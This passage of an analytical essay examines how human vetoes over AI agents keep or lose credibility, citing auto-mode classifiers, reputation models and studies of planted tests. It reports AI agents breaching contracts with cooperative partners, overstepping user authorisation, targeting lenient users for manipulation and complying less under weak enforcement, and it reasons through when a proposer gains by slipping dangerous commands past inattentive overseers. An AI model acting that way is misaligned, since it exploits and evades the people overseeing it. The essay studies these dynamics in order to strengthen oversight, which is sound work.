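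After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. (If there is nobody to ask, the process ends instead, according to the earlier post.) False alarms alone would rarely trigger this, since at a rate of 0.4 per cent it would take about 5,000 actions to produce twenty. They can cluster, because an agent that keeps attempting the same task may repeatedly run into the same misunderstanding. Usually, though, the user will get her veto back when the agent is repeatedly trying something that looks dangerous, so the decisions that reach her will be harder than the ones she used to make.

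She will have had little recent practice at reading commands, the situation Bainbridge described in 1983. But she may be better placed than the testers, because she hasn't just clicked through fifty prompts and because the return to manual approval is a sign that something may be wrong, which should make her quicker to refuse. Anthropic has published no measurement of how well people judge commands at this point, so it is unclear whether these advantages outweigh the lack of practice.

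In the experiment, testers rarely stopped the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They stopped six of 116, about 5 per cent, compared with nearly 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked.

A user in auto mode still practices judging plans, but that is a different skill from spotting a destructive command. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so a user who follows this advice will read commands only when a mistake would be most serious.

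Auto mode also gives the classifier, rather than the user, a record of vetoes. These vetoes are frequent, and at the software company Gusto about one session in ten includes at least one. But the agent can learn very little from them about what the user would refuse.

### How a record could reach an AI system

In the reputation models, the proposer knows the overseer's past decisions and draws conclusions from them. An AI system does neither automatically. The language models behind these agents do not change when a user clicks "approve". The user's past decisions can influence them through later training, through text they read before writing the next plan, or through what they have already learned about people in general.

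#### Training on past decisions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how developers can turn users' reactions, such as a heart or a thumbs-down, into a training signal. Developers could use approvals and rejections of plans in the same way. In one common method, the developer has the model attempt the same task several times, scores the attempts, and trains the model to make those that scored above the group's average more likely.

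Suppose the manager's system drafts eight plans for the same week, and each plan earns 1 if she approves it and 0 if she doesn't. A plan that closes customer accounts saves money and earns an extra 0.4 if she approves it. If none of the eight closes an account and she approves them all, every plan earns the average and training changes nothing. If one plan closes accounts and she rejects it, it scores 0.875 below the average, and training makes such plans rarer. If she approves it, it scores 0.35 above the average, and training makes them more common.

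As with Bayes' rule, only approving a demanding plan does damage, but here the model doesn't need to form any belief about her.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, used this method to train small language models to set prices in a market with one rival. Some of the models faced a rival that copied their last price, so it matched any price cut one period later, and these models learned to keep their prices high. Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself and forced one of the two to cut its price by 10 per cent. The other did not react, and the cut was profitable. Without a forced cut, both kept their prices high, although neither would have punished the other for cutting.

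A model trained under strict overseers might keep restraining its proposals under a manager who never rejects any. Her unused veto would then seem to work indefinitely, although the restraint would come from the model's training under the earlier overseers.

Tran and Yu also found that the models learned only from actions they readily tried. A price war would have been profitable against a rival that kept undercutting, but the models tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities and never learned to use it. A system that almost never drafts a demanding plan may likewise take a very long time to discover that the manager would approve one. The result shows what such training can do with small models in a simple market, and larger models may explore more.

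#### Memory and documents

A model can also read about the manager's decisions in its context, the text it receives with a task. This might include a log of earlier plans, notes the system saved, or her emails.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested how such text affects obedience to a rule. They had twelve language models choose a supplier for a purchase covered by an environmental regulation. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions mentioned the regulation neutrally and described an audit as unlikely and the fine as small, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 8 per cent of the time. This rose to 92 per cent when the instructions also mentioned that another company had paid a fine. Gemini 3 Flash went from 12 to 80 per cent. Both models reacted to a penalty on someone else, as the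 paper mills did.

News that another company had escaped an audit had less effect, and lowered compliance significantly in only two models. But models often complied less when told that enforcement was weak than when enforcement wasn't mentioned. Under the neutral wording, the description of weak enforcement cut Kimi K2.5's compliance from 93 to 40 per cent. By analogy, telling an AI system that the manager has never rejected a plan could be worse than telling it nothing.

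The analogy is loose, because a fine takes money and a veto only stops a plan. The instructions also described enforcement in a sentence instead of giving a history of decisions, and some models may have reacted to the alarming mention of a fine without inferring anything about the regulator. Two of the twelve models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, followed the neutrally worded rule at least 84 per cent of the time regardless of what the instructions implied about enforcement.

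The contents of an approval log also matter. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a firm that is unsure whether its inspector can carry out audits. After a long enough silence, the firm expects few audits even from an inspector who is trying as hard as possible, but an audit that finds nothing wrong can interrupt this. If the manager's log records only "approved", it doesn't show whether she studied a plan or waved it through.

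Other text may reveal that difference without her intending it. Timestamps in the log, if it has them, may show that she approved a nine-page plan after four seconds. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2026) studies a version of the chain-store game in which outside evidence about the chain's type arrives every period. The reputation of a chain that would rather not fight then tends to decline gradually, although it may still deter competitors early in the game. Competitors in the original model learned nothing during a quiet period, but an AI system that can read the manager's calendar and messages may learn a good deal during one.

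#### What a model knows about people

An AI system with no record of the manager still has expectations about how the manager will act, because its training text describes how people behave. That text can include reports that users approve 97 per cent of prompts and that testers stopped 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands.

A calculating proposer could use these figures to decide whether to try a dangerous command. Suppose it gains one unit if the command gets through. If the user has a 13.6 per cent chance of stopping the command, the proposer gains on average by trying it unless it would lose more than about six units when stopped. If the chance is 5 per cent, the loss would have to exceed 19 units to deter it. Even an overseer with a spotless record could face such a proposer because other overseers are inattentive.

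Some current models take advantage of cooperative partners. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had AI agents make contracts as suppliers and customers and then decide whether to keep them. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned more than a benchmark agent by breaking contracts with a cooperative customer in up to 42 per cent of games. When a partner broke a contract, the language-model agents responded with a breach of their own in at least 89.5 per cent of games. They can therefore respond to a partner's behaviour within a game, which is the minimum needed for an overseer's reputation for vetoing to influence them.

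### New models and many copies

Companies often replace their AI models. If the new model reads the same log as the old one, the manager's past vetoes can still make her threat credible. If the old model learned her record only through training, that record may be lost when the model is replaced, unless the developer trains the new one on the same decisions. Without the log or that training, her credibility at first depends on the new model's predictions about people in general.

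Replacing the model can also remove restraint that came from its developer's training rather than from the manager's veto. Demanding plans may then suddenly appear after years without any, and the manager would probably conclude, wrongly, that her veto threat had lost credibility.

One model can also run as many copies at once. Suppose fifty copies draft plans for the manager, and each starts with the one-in-a-thousand belief from the earlier example, under which at most nine vetoes establish that she always rejects demanding plans. If the copies take turns and share a log, nine vetoes are enough for all of them. She may need 450, nine for each copy, if each has a record of only its own plans. But with a shared log, once one copy finds that she overlooks account closures on page nine, the other forty-nine can use that information too.

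When a developer trains one model on the decisions of many overseers, each overseer has little influence on it. If 10,000 managers contribute equally, one manager who becomes stricter can change the overall rejection rate by at most a hundredth of a percentage point. She bears the whole loss from a reputational veto, while other people get almost all of the benefit. If everyone reasons this way, nobody has a motive to reject an acceptable plan, and how demanding the model becomes depends on the average overseer.

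Pooling doesn't guarantee that the model will treat everyone alike. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave good ratings to harmful answers. Even when these users were a very small minority, the model could learn to target them for manipulation. Similarly, a model could in principle learn to recognise managers who approve anything.

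### Proposers that do not calculate

An AI system may send a bad plan without considering the chance of a veto. Anthropic's earlier post lists two reasons for dangerous actions that fit this description. An agent may misjudge what a command will affect, or it may be so eager to finish a task that it exceeds what the user authorised. Anthropic had tuned its classifier to these two because it had examples of both from internal tests.

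A veto threat deters only deliberate overreach, so if an AI overreaches only by mistake, the manager's one protection is her ability to catch its errors. A long run of approvals won't make such an AI bolder, so only the second claim about disuse, that the manager loses her skill at reviewing proposals, applies here.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), which designs reputation penalties for AI agents that sell in online marketplaces, makes a related objection to the theory. Its seller is a language model whose behaviour depends on how its instructions are worded, so a rule that would change a rational seller's behaviour may not change the model's. Similarly, a preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning in the contracting experiments classified only 55.6 per cent of the suppliers' breaches as deliberate.

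Overseers can't easily tell which kind of proposer they have by looking at its proposals. Some of the models that Tran and Yu trained kept prices high because they had learned to avoid punishment, and others because they had learned to match their rival's price. Pairs of each kind charged the same prices and earned about the same profits, and only a forced price cut revealed the difference. Similarly, a year of moderate plans doesn't show whether an AI is proposing them to avoid a veto.

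The manager also can't rely on what agents say about their own behaviour. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents moved towards their partners' choices about as much as people did, but showed little of the mutual adjustment found between people. The agents' statements about who was responsible had little to do with how they had compromised. Tran and Yu found that several models wrote about price wars, but of these only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

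### An experiment that is still missing

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given an AI proposer different histories of an overseer's vetoes and compared what it proposed next, though several come close.

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) includes a repeated take-it-or-leave-it game played by 300 pairs of language-model agents. In each of ten rounds, one agent offered to share a sum and the other accepted or rejected the offer. The average offer fell from 40.0 to 26.9. Rejections rose to 19 per cent in the seventh round and then dropped to about 2 per cent. Proposers may have learned that responders would settle for less, or responders may have given up resisting. Because the rejections arose during play, the game cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

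Other studies show that a shared history affects some models more than others. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), ChatGPT-4 and Claude exchanged more in a repeated trust game than in a single round, but Bard did not. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) found that repetition changed the choices of GPT-4o more than those of Mistral Large. Developers have since replaced all of these models. *CoopEval* (2026) tests language models in games with repetition and reputation and records how they act after each move by a partner, but the partners' histories are of cooperation, not vetoes.

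Experiments on how models behave when they believe they are monitored address a different question, because an overseer can monitor every proposal without rejecting any. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) gave models questions that contained hints and checked whether they mentioned the hints in their reasoning. They did so 20.7 per cent of the time normally and 21.8 per cent when told that someone was observing their reasoning, a difference that chance could easily explain. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) distinguishes having an audience from being monitored by telling some models that researchers will be their audience but are not monitoring them. Neither study tells the models whether the observer has ever refused anything.

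Okamoto and colleagues suggest that future work give agents a lasting memory of past enforcement. For vetoes, researchers could give the same model the same task with different logs of the overseer's past decisions. One log might contain fifty approvals of moderate plans, another fifty approvals that include some outrageous plans, and a third the same approvals followed by a recent rejection. If the reputation argument applies to the model, the first log should change its next plan very little and the second should make the plan more demanding. If the first log also made the plan more demanding, an unused veto would be losing its force even though the overseer had approved nothing she should have refused.

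## Keeping a veto credible and practised without rejecting good proposals

A manager who fears that her veto is losing credibility could occasionally reject a plan just to show that she can, as Roosevelt did if the story that he looked for a bill to veto is true. The company then loses a good plan and any savings from it.

Vetoing a sound proposal just to look strict also teaches the proposer a false rule. If a developer trains the manager's AI system on her decisions, such a veto makes the system less likely to repeat whatever set the rejected draft apart, perhaps a sensible change of supplier.

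If the proposer realises that she rejects some plans regardless of what they contain, it gains less by making moderate offers. In the running example, the proposer offers 0.5 instead of 1 when it sees more than a 50 per cent chance that she would veto an offer of 1. If she also vetoes one moderate offer in ten, that chance has to exceed 55 per cent. Arbitrary vetoes therefore weaken the deterrent unless they also make the proposer expect more vetoes of demanding plans. Colleagues who can't see why she rejected a plan may also question whether the company needs her approval.

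### Vetoing to look able

An overseer may also reject good proposals to impress whoever decides whether she keeps her job. *A Political Economy of the Separation of Electoral Origin* (Buisseret, 2013) models this with a proposer, a veto player and a voter. The proposer and the veto player are each either able or weak, and the voter doesn't know which. An able proposer always sends a good policy, and a weak one does so half the time. An able veto player can tell whether a policy is good, but a weak one can only guess. The voter sees whether a policy succeeds if it passes, but never learns whether a rejected policy would have succeeded. The voter then decides whom to re-elect, and both politicians care almost entirely about being re-elected.

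Suppose half of all proposers are able, so that three policies in four are good. A weak veto player would serve the voter best by passing everything, since each policy is more likely to be good than bad. But able veto players reject the bad quarter, so a weak one can look able by vetoing. When the voter can re-elect the two politicians separately, a weak veto player therefore rejects a quarter of policies too. She picks them without knowing which are bad, so three quarters of those she rejects are good. Because she vetoes as often as an able veto player, the voter learns nothing about her ability from a veto.

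A weak veto player has less incentive to veto just to look able if the voter has to keep or dismiss both politicians together, as in a parliamentary system, where one vote determines both the legislature and the government. A veto that makes the veto player look able also makes the proposer look weak. If able proposers are common enough, the voter replaces both politicians after any veto. When half of veto players are able, this happens if at least a third of proposers are able too. A weak veto player then gains nothing from a veto and passes everything. An able one still rejects bad policies, because the voter would also dismiss her if she let one pass and it failed, and she cares slightly about the result.

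One drawback of joint election is that the voter can't keep an able veto player while dismissing a weak proposer. Buisseret shows that separate elections would always be better if the voter knew how able both politicians were. Even when she doesn't know, separate elections can be better if able proposers are rare. As evidence, Buisseret notes that presidents get a smaller share of their proposals through the legislature than prime ministers do, but acknowledges that many other theories also predict this. The published version, *Together or Apart?* (2016), keeps the argument that joint election reduces "spurious obstruction".

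A company that rates the manager by how many plans she stops gives her the same incentive as a separately elected veto player. It would do better to judge her and the AI system together, by whether suppliers get paid and shipments arrive. It could also ask a second person to review some of the plans she rejected. In Buisseret's model, a weak veto player can conceal their weakness by vetoing a policy, because the voter never learns how it would have turned out.

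### Alternatives to a veto for show

An overseer can maintain her will to reject, her skill to judge, or both, without turning down good plans.

| Practice | Does it show or support will? | Does it maintain skill? |
|---|---|---|
| Planting flawed plans among real ones | Only if the proposer learns the results | Yes, for flaws like the planted ones |
| Examining a random sample in full | Somewhat, by making a veto more likely | Yes |
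| Recording a judgement before seeing the plan | Somewhat, if a colleague sees it | Yes, including the skill to draft |
| Returning plans for revision | Yes, if a return costs the proposer something | Somewhat |
| Publishing the grounds for rejection | Yes, for vetoes she has reason to cast | A little |
| Making fewer but weightier decisions | Not directly | It protects attention but reduces practice |

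Airports have used planted tests for years, so there is much better evidence about these than about the other practices.

### Planted weapons in airport baggage

Airport security officers search X-ray images of bags for bombs, guns and knives, which hardly ever appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts a stored image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4 per cent of bags. An officer who suspects a weapon presses a button and immediately learns whether the software inserted it. If it did, she checks the image of the bag again without the weapon. In the European Union, officers who find too few of the inserted weapons must take extra training.

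Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers saw at one European airport over four years. They compared officers' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Officers caught 79 per cent of these items. An officer who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50 per cent better odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79 per cent chance to about 85 per cent. Planted images therefore measure at least part of the skill of catching real items. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues had found such a link in one dataset but not in another.

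This correlation doesn't show that planted tests make anyone better at finding weapons. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets improve searching by having students look for a letter T among Ls. Only one display in ten contained a T, and students got no feedback on their answers. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a T, and pointed it out afterwards, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms were rare with or without the extra displays. A further experiment suggested that the extra displays helped because students came to expect more targets, not because of the feedback.

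*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives a less encouraging result. Volunteers searched for simulated tumours under two arrangements with equal workloads. In one, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and the time saved was spent on extra images that all contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 per cent. With the planted images, people found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, and they were about equally good at telling images with a target from those without. Only 14 people did the initial searching, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

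If the manager raised more false alarms, she would reject more good plans, which the planted tests were supposed to avoid. So the company should count her false alarms as well as her catches.

### What thirty catches prove

Suppose the company plants 30 flawed plans over several months and the manager catches them all. If she misses a share m of such plans, her chance of catching 30 in a row is (1 − m)^30, which falls to 5 per cent when m is 9.5 per cent. At the 95 per cent confidence level, the company therefore can't rule out that she misses almost one flawed plan in ten. If she had missed one of the 30, the upper bound on m would have been about 15 per cent. With no misses, it would take 299 planted plans to bring the bound below 1 per cent.

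Telling good overseers from slightly better ones takes even more tests. Buser and colleagues measured the reliability of officers' scores, which is the share of the variation that reflects real differences between officers. To reach a reliability of 0.7, which they treat as a minimum, they needed 93 planted images per officer in the first half-year and 189 in the last. By then most scores were high, so officers were harder to tell apart. The officers may have become more skilled or come to recognise the stored images.

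Real flaws would provide the same evidence far more slowly. Suppose the manager's system now sends her ten plans every working day, and one in 500 is flawed. If she catches every flaw, she will have grounds for a veto about once every 50 working days and will need six years to reach 30 catches. At her old rate of one plan a week, she would wait nearly ten years for the first. Even at ten plans a day, there is a 37 per cent chance that she sees no flawed plan in 50 working days and a 5 per cent chance that she sees none in 150, so she could judge every plan correctly for seven months without making a justified veto.

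If the company planted flaws in 2.9 per cent of plans, the rate the airport aimed for, she would see 30 planted flaws in about 100 working days. When she reviewed only one plan a week, 30 plans with planted flaws would have been more than half of a year's total. Planting flaws therefore can't provide much evidence about an overseer who makes few decisions.

### Problems with planted flaws

All these calculations assume that the planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 planted images and judged 34 per cent of them unrealistic in some way. For example, a bomb might seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it.

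In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed the images to 83 other officers. Weapons lying at an odd angle to everything else were easier to find, but without those images the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent. Weapons that seemed to pass through other objects were not noticeably easier to find. A planted business plan might be easier to recognise, for instance if it names a supplier the manager has never heard of. The company could make this less likely by changing one payment date in a genuine plan.

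Planted flaws may also train people to look for the wrong thing. When Becker and colleagues had students search for two letters, the planted displays mainly helped them find whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. Eye tracking showed that students looked more readily at shapes resembling that letter but did not inspect more of the display. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an older experiment in which planting one kind of tool helped people find a rarer tool, but showing them a water bottle in 44 per cent of trials did not help them find guns. A manager who has practised spotting wrong payment dates may therefore be no better at noticing that a plan omits a supplier's warning.

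Even if the manager catches every planted flaw, the AI system has no reason to rate her more highly if only her employer sees the results. The company could put her overall catch rate in the log that the system reads, but should leave out the individual flaws she missed, because those would show the system what she overlooks.

A high catch rate would still be weak evidence that she is willing to use her veto. When planted flaws make up 2.9 per cent of plans and real ones 0.2 per cent, about 94 per cent of the flaws she sees are planted. She can reject a flawed plan expecting it to be a test, which is easier than holding up a real payment run. A lenient manager would also reject a plan that paid a supplier twice. To test firmness, some planted plans would have to include steps that only a firm manager would refuse, such as closing an account before anyone has phoned the customer.

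### Examining some plans in full

The manager could examine a few randomly chosen plans in full, checking every payment against its contract and phoning someone about every account the plan would close. If she does this for one plan in ten, she will find a real flaw only about once every two years, but she will practise the whole method every day on real plans rather than planted ones.

Random examination can also deter a proposer that is counting on her to skim. Suppose everyone knows she is firm, but her ordinary reading catches only 40 per cent of hidden account closures. In the running example, the proposer will try one because it expects a veto less than half the time. If she fully examines one plan in ten and catches every closure in those plans, the chance of a veto rises to 46 per cent, which is still too low. At one in five it reaches 52 per cent, and the proposer submits a safe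 plan instead. The proposer must not know in advance which plans she will examine, and Dilmé and Garrett's model suggests that she shouldn't reveal it afterwards either.

She can practise drafting as well as checking. Before opening some of the plans, she could write down which suppliers she would pay first and which accounts she would keep open. If the plan differs, she has to find out who is right, and sometimes she will find that she missed something. This would exercise the kind of knowledge that the accountants in the automation study had lost. If a colleague also sees her notes, she would be embarrassed to approve something she had ruled out in them, which could make her a little more willing to veto it. But the notes take time to write, and she and the system can agree and both be wrong.

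### Sending plans back, with reasons

When a good plan has one bad part, the manager can return it and say what has to change, rather than reject the whole plan or accept the bad part. The system then learns which part she objected to, and the company gets the rest of the plan a little later.

A return is a weak deterrent if the system can resubmit within the hour, so the company could make a returned plan wait until the next day. The return would then be a real veto for that day. Overseers can also stop returning plans as they stop reading them. In the code-review study by Yu and colleagues, requests for changes fell by half as reviewers gained experience with AI agents, though better code could also explain the drop.

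Publishing the reason for each rejection lets proposers learn more from a single veto. If the manager writes that she rejected a plan because it closed an account before anyone had phoned the customer, the system doesn't have to infer which part of the plan she objected to. Colleagues can check whether the reason is true, so she would find it harder to veto for show. Other proposers can learn from it too, as federal agencies could from the letters that Graham's office published. But a proposer may meet the stated objection and ignore its purpose, for example by placing a call that nobody answers and then closing the account.

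### Fewer but weightier decisions

Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, and they did worse late in a session. A company could therefore try to save its overseers' attention by sending them only the plans that most need review.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this with 125 actions by a coding agent, about two thirds of which Turan had labelled as needing approval or blocking. A language model scores how risky each action looks, and the riskier ones go to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until it reaches a set capacity. After that, its reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20 per cent.

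| Reviews before she tires | Safest share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, the reviewer lets through more danger when she reviews everything. Turan notes that this follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way and is not a finding about real people. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, and the actions are deliberately difficult. The percentages are therefore no guide to how many plans a manager should read, but the model does show how extra review can make a system less safe if tiredness makes the reviewer worse at the decisions that matter.

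Filtering also increases the share of flawed plans among those she sees. Suppose a filter automatically approves nine tenths of the manager's sound plans and sends her the rest along with every flawed plan. She now reads about one plan a day, and one in 51 is flawed instead of one in 500. She still has grounds for a veto only once every 50 working days, but she has far more time for each plan. But if the filter approves a flawed plan by mistake, she never sees it. If it sends her only one kind of plan, she gets no practice with the others.

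### Rotating reviewers and auditing long runs

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, so that nobody handles too large a share of the AI agents' code. They also propose streak audits, in which a second person checks the work of any reviewer who has approved a long run of changes. They have not tested either measure.

Rotating reviewers might help because approval in the study rose with the number of AI-written changes a person had reviewed. If five people shared the work, each would take five times as long to reach the same number. That would delay habituation, but would prevent it only if time away from reviewing restores people's attention, which the study did not measure. If reviewers approved more because they had learned what the agents do well, rotation would also waste that knowledge.

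Moving a reviewer from one AI agent to another probably wouldn't help. Among people who had reviewed several agents, approval rose by 9 to 10 percentage points for each of the three agents with the most data. This comparison uses only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, but it suggests that reviewers should rotate to a different kind of work, such as checking code written by people.

Rotating managers can also weaken the reputation for firmness. If the system has information that a new manager takes over each month, one manager's veto is of little use in predicting how the next will decide. The company could reduce this problem by having all managers apply the same published grounds and record their decisions in one log.

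The usefulness of a streak audit depends on how often a careful reviewer would reject something. Yu and colleagues' reviewers approved 42 per cent of changes in the last tenth of their reviews. At that rate, ten approvals in a row would happen by chance about once in 5,000 attempts, so a run of ten would justify a second look, although some reviewers approve more than others. If only one plan in 500 is flawed, even a perfect reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of approving fifty-two in a row, so an audit triggered by the manager's original record would flag almost everyone.

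Auditors can't rely on how long a decision took, either. The median time from when a code change was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while reviewers left fewer comments. Yu and colleagues think the changes spent most of the extra time waiting in a queue.

A reviewer who knows that a long run of approvals triggers an audit can avoid the audit by occasionally rejecting a sound proposal. The second reader should therefore examine the plans she approved, and the company should not count the length of the run against her.
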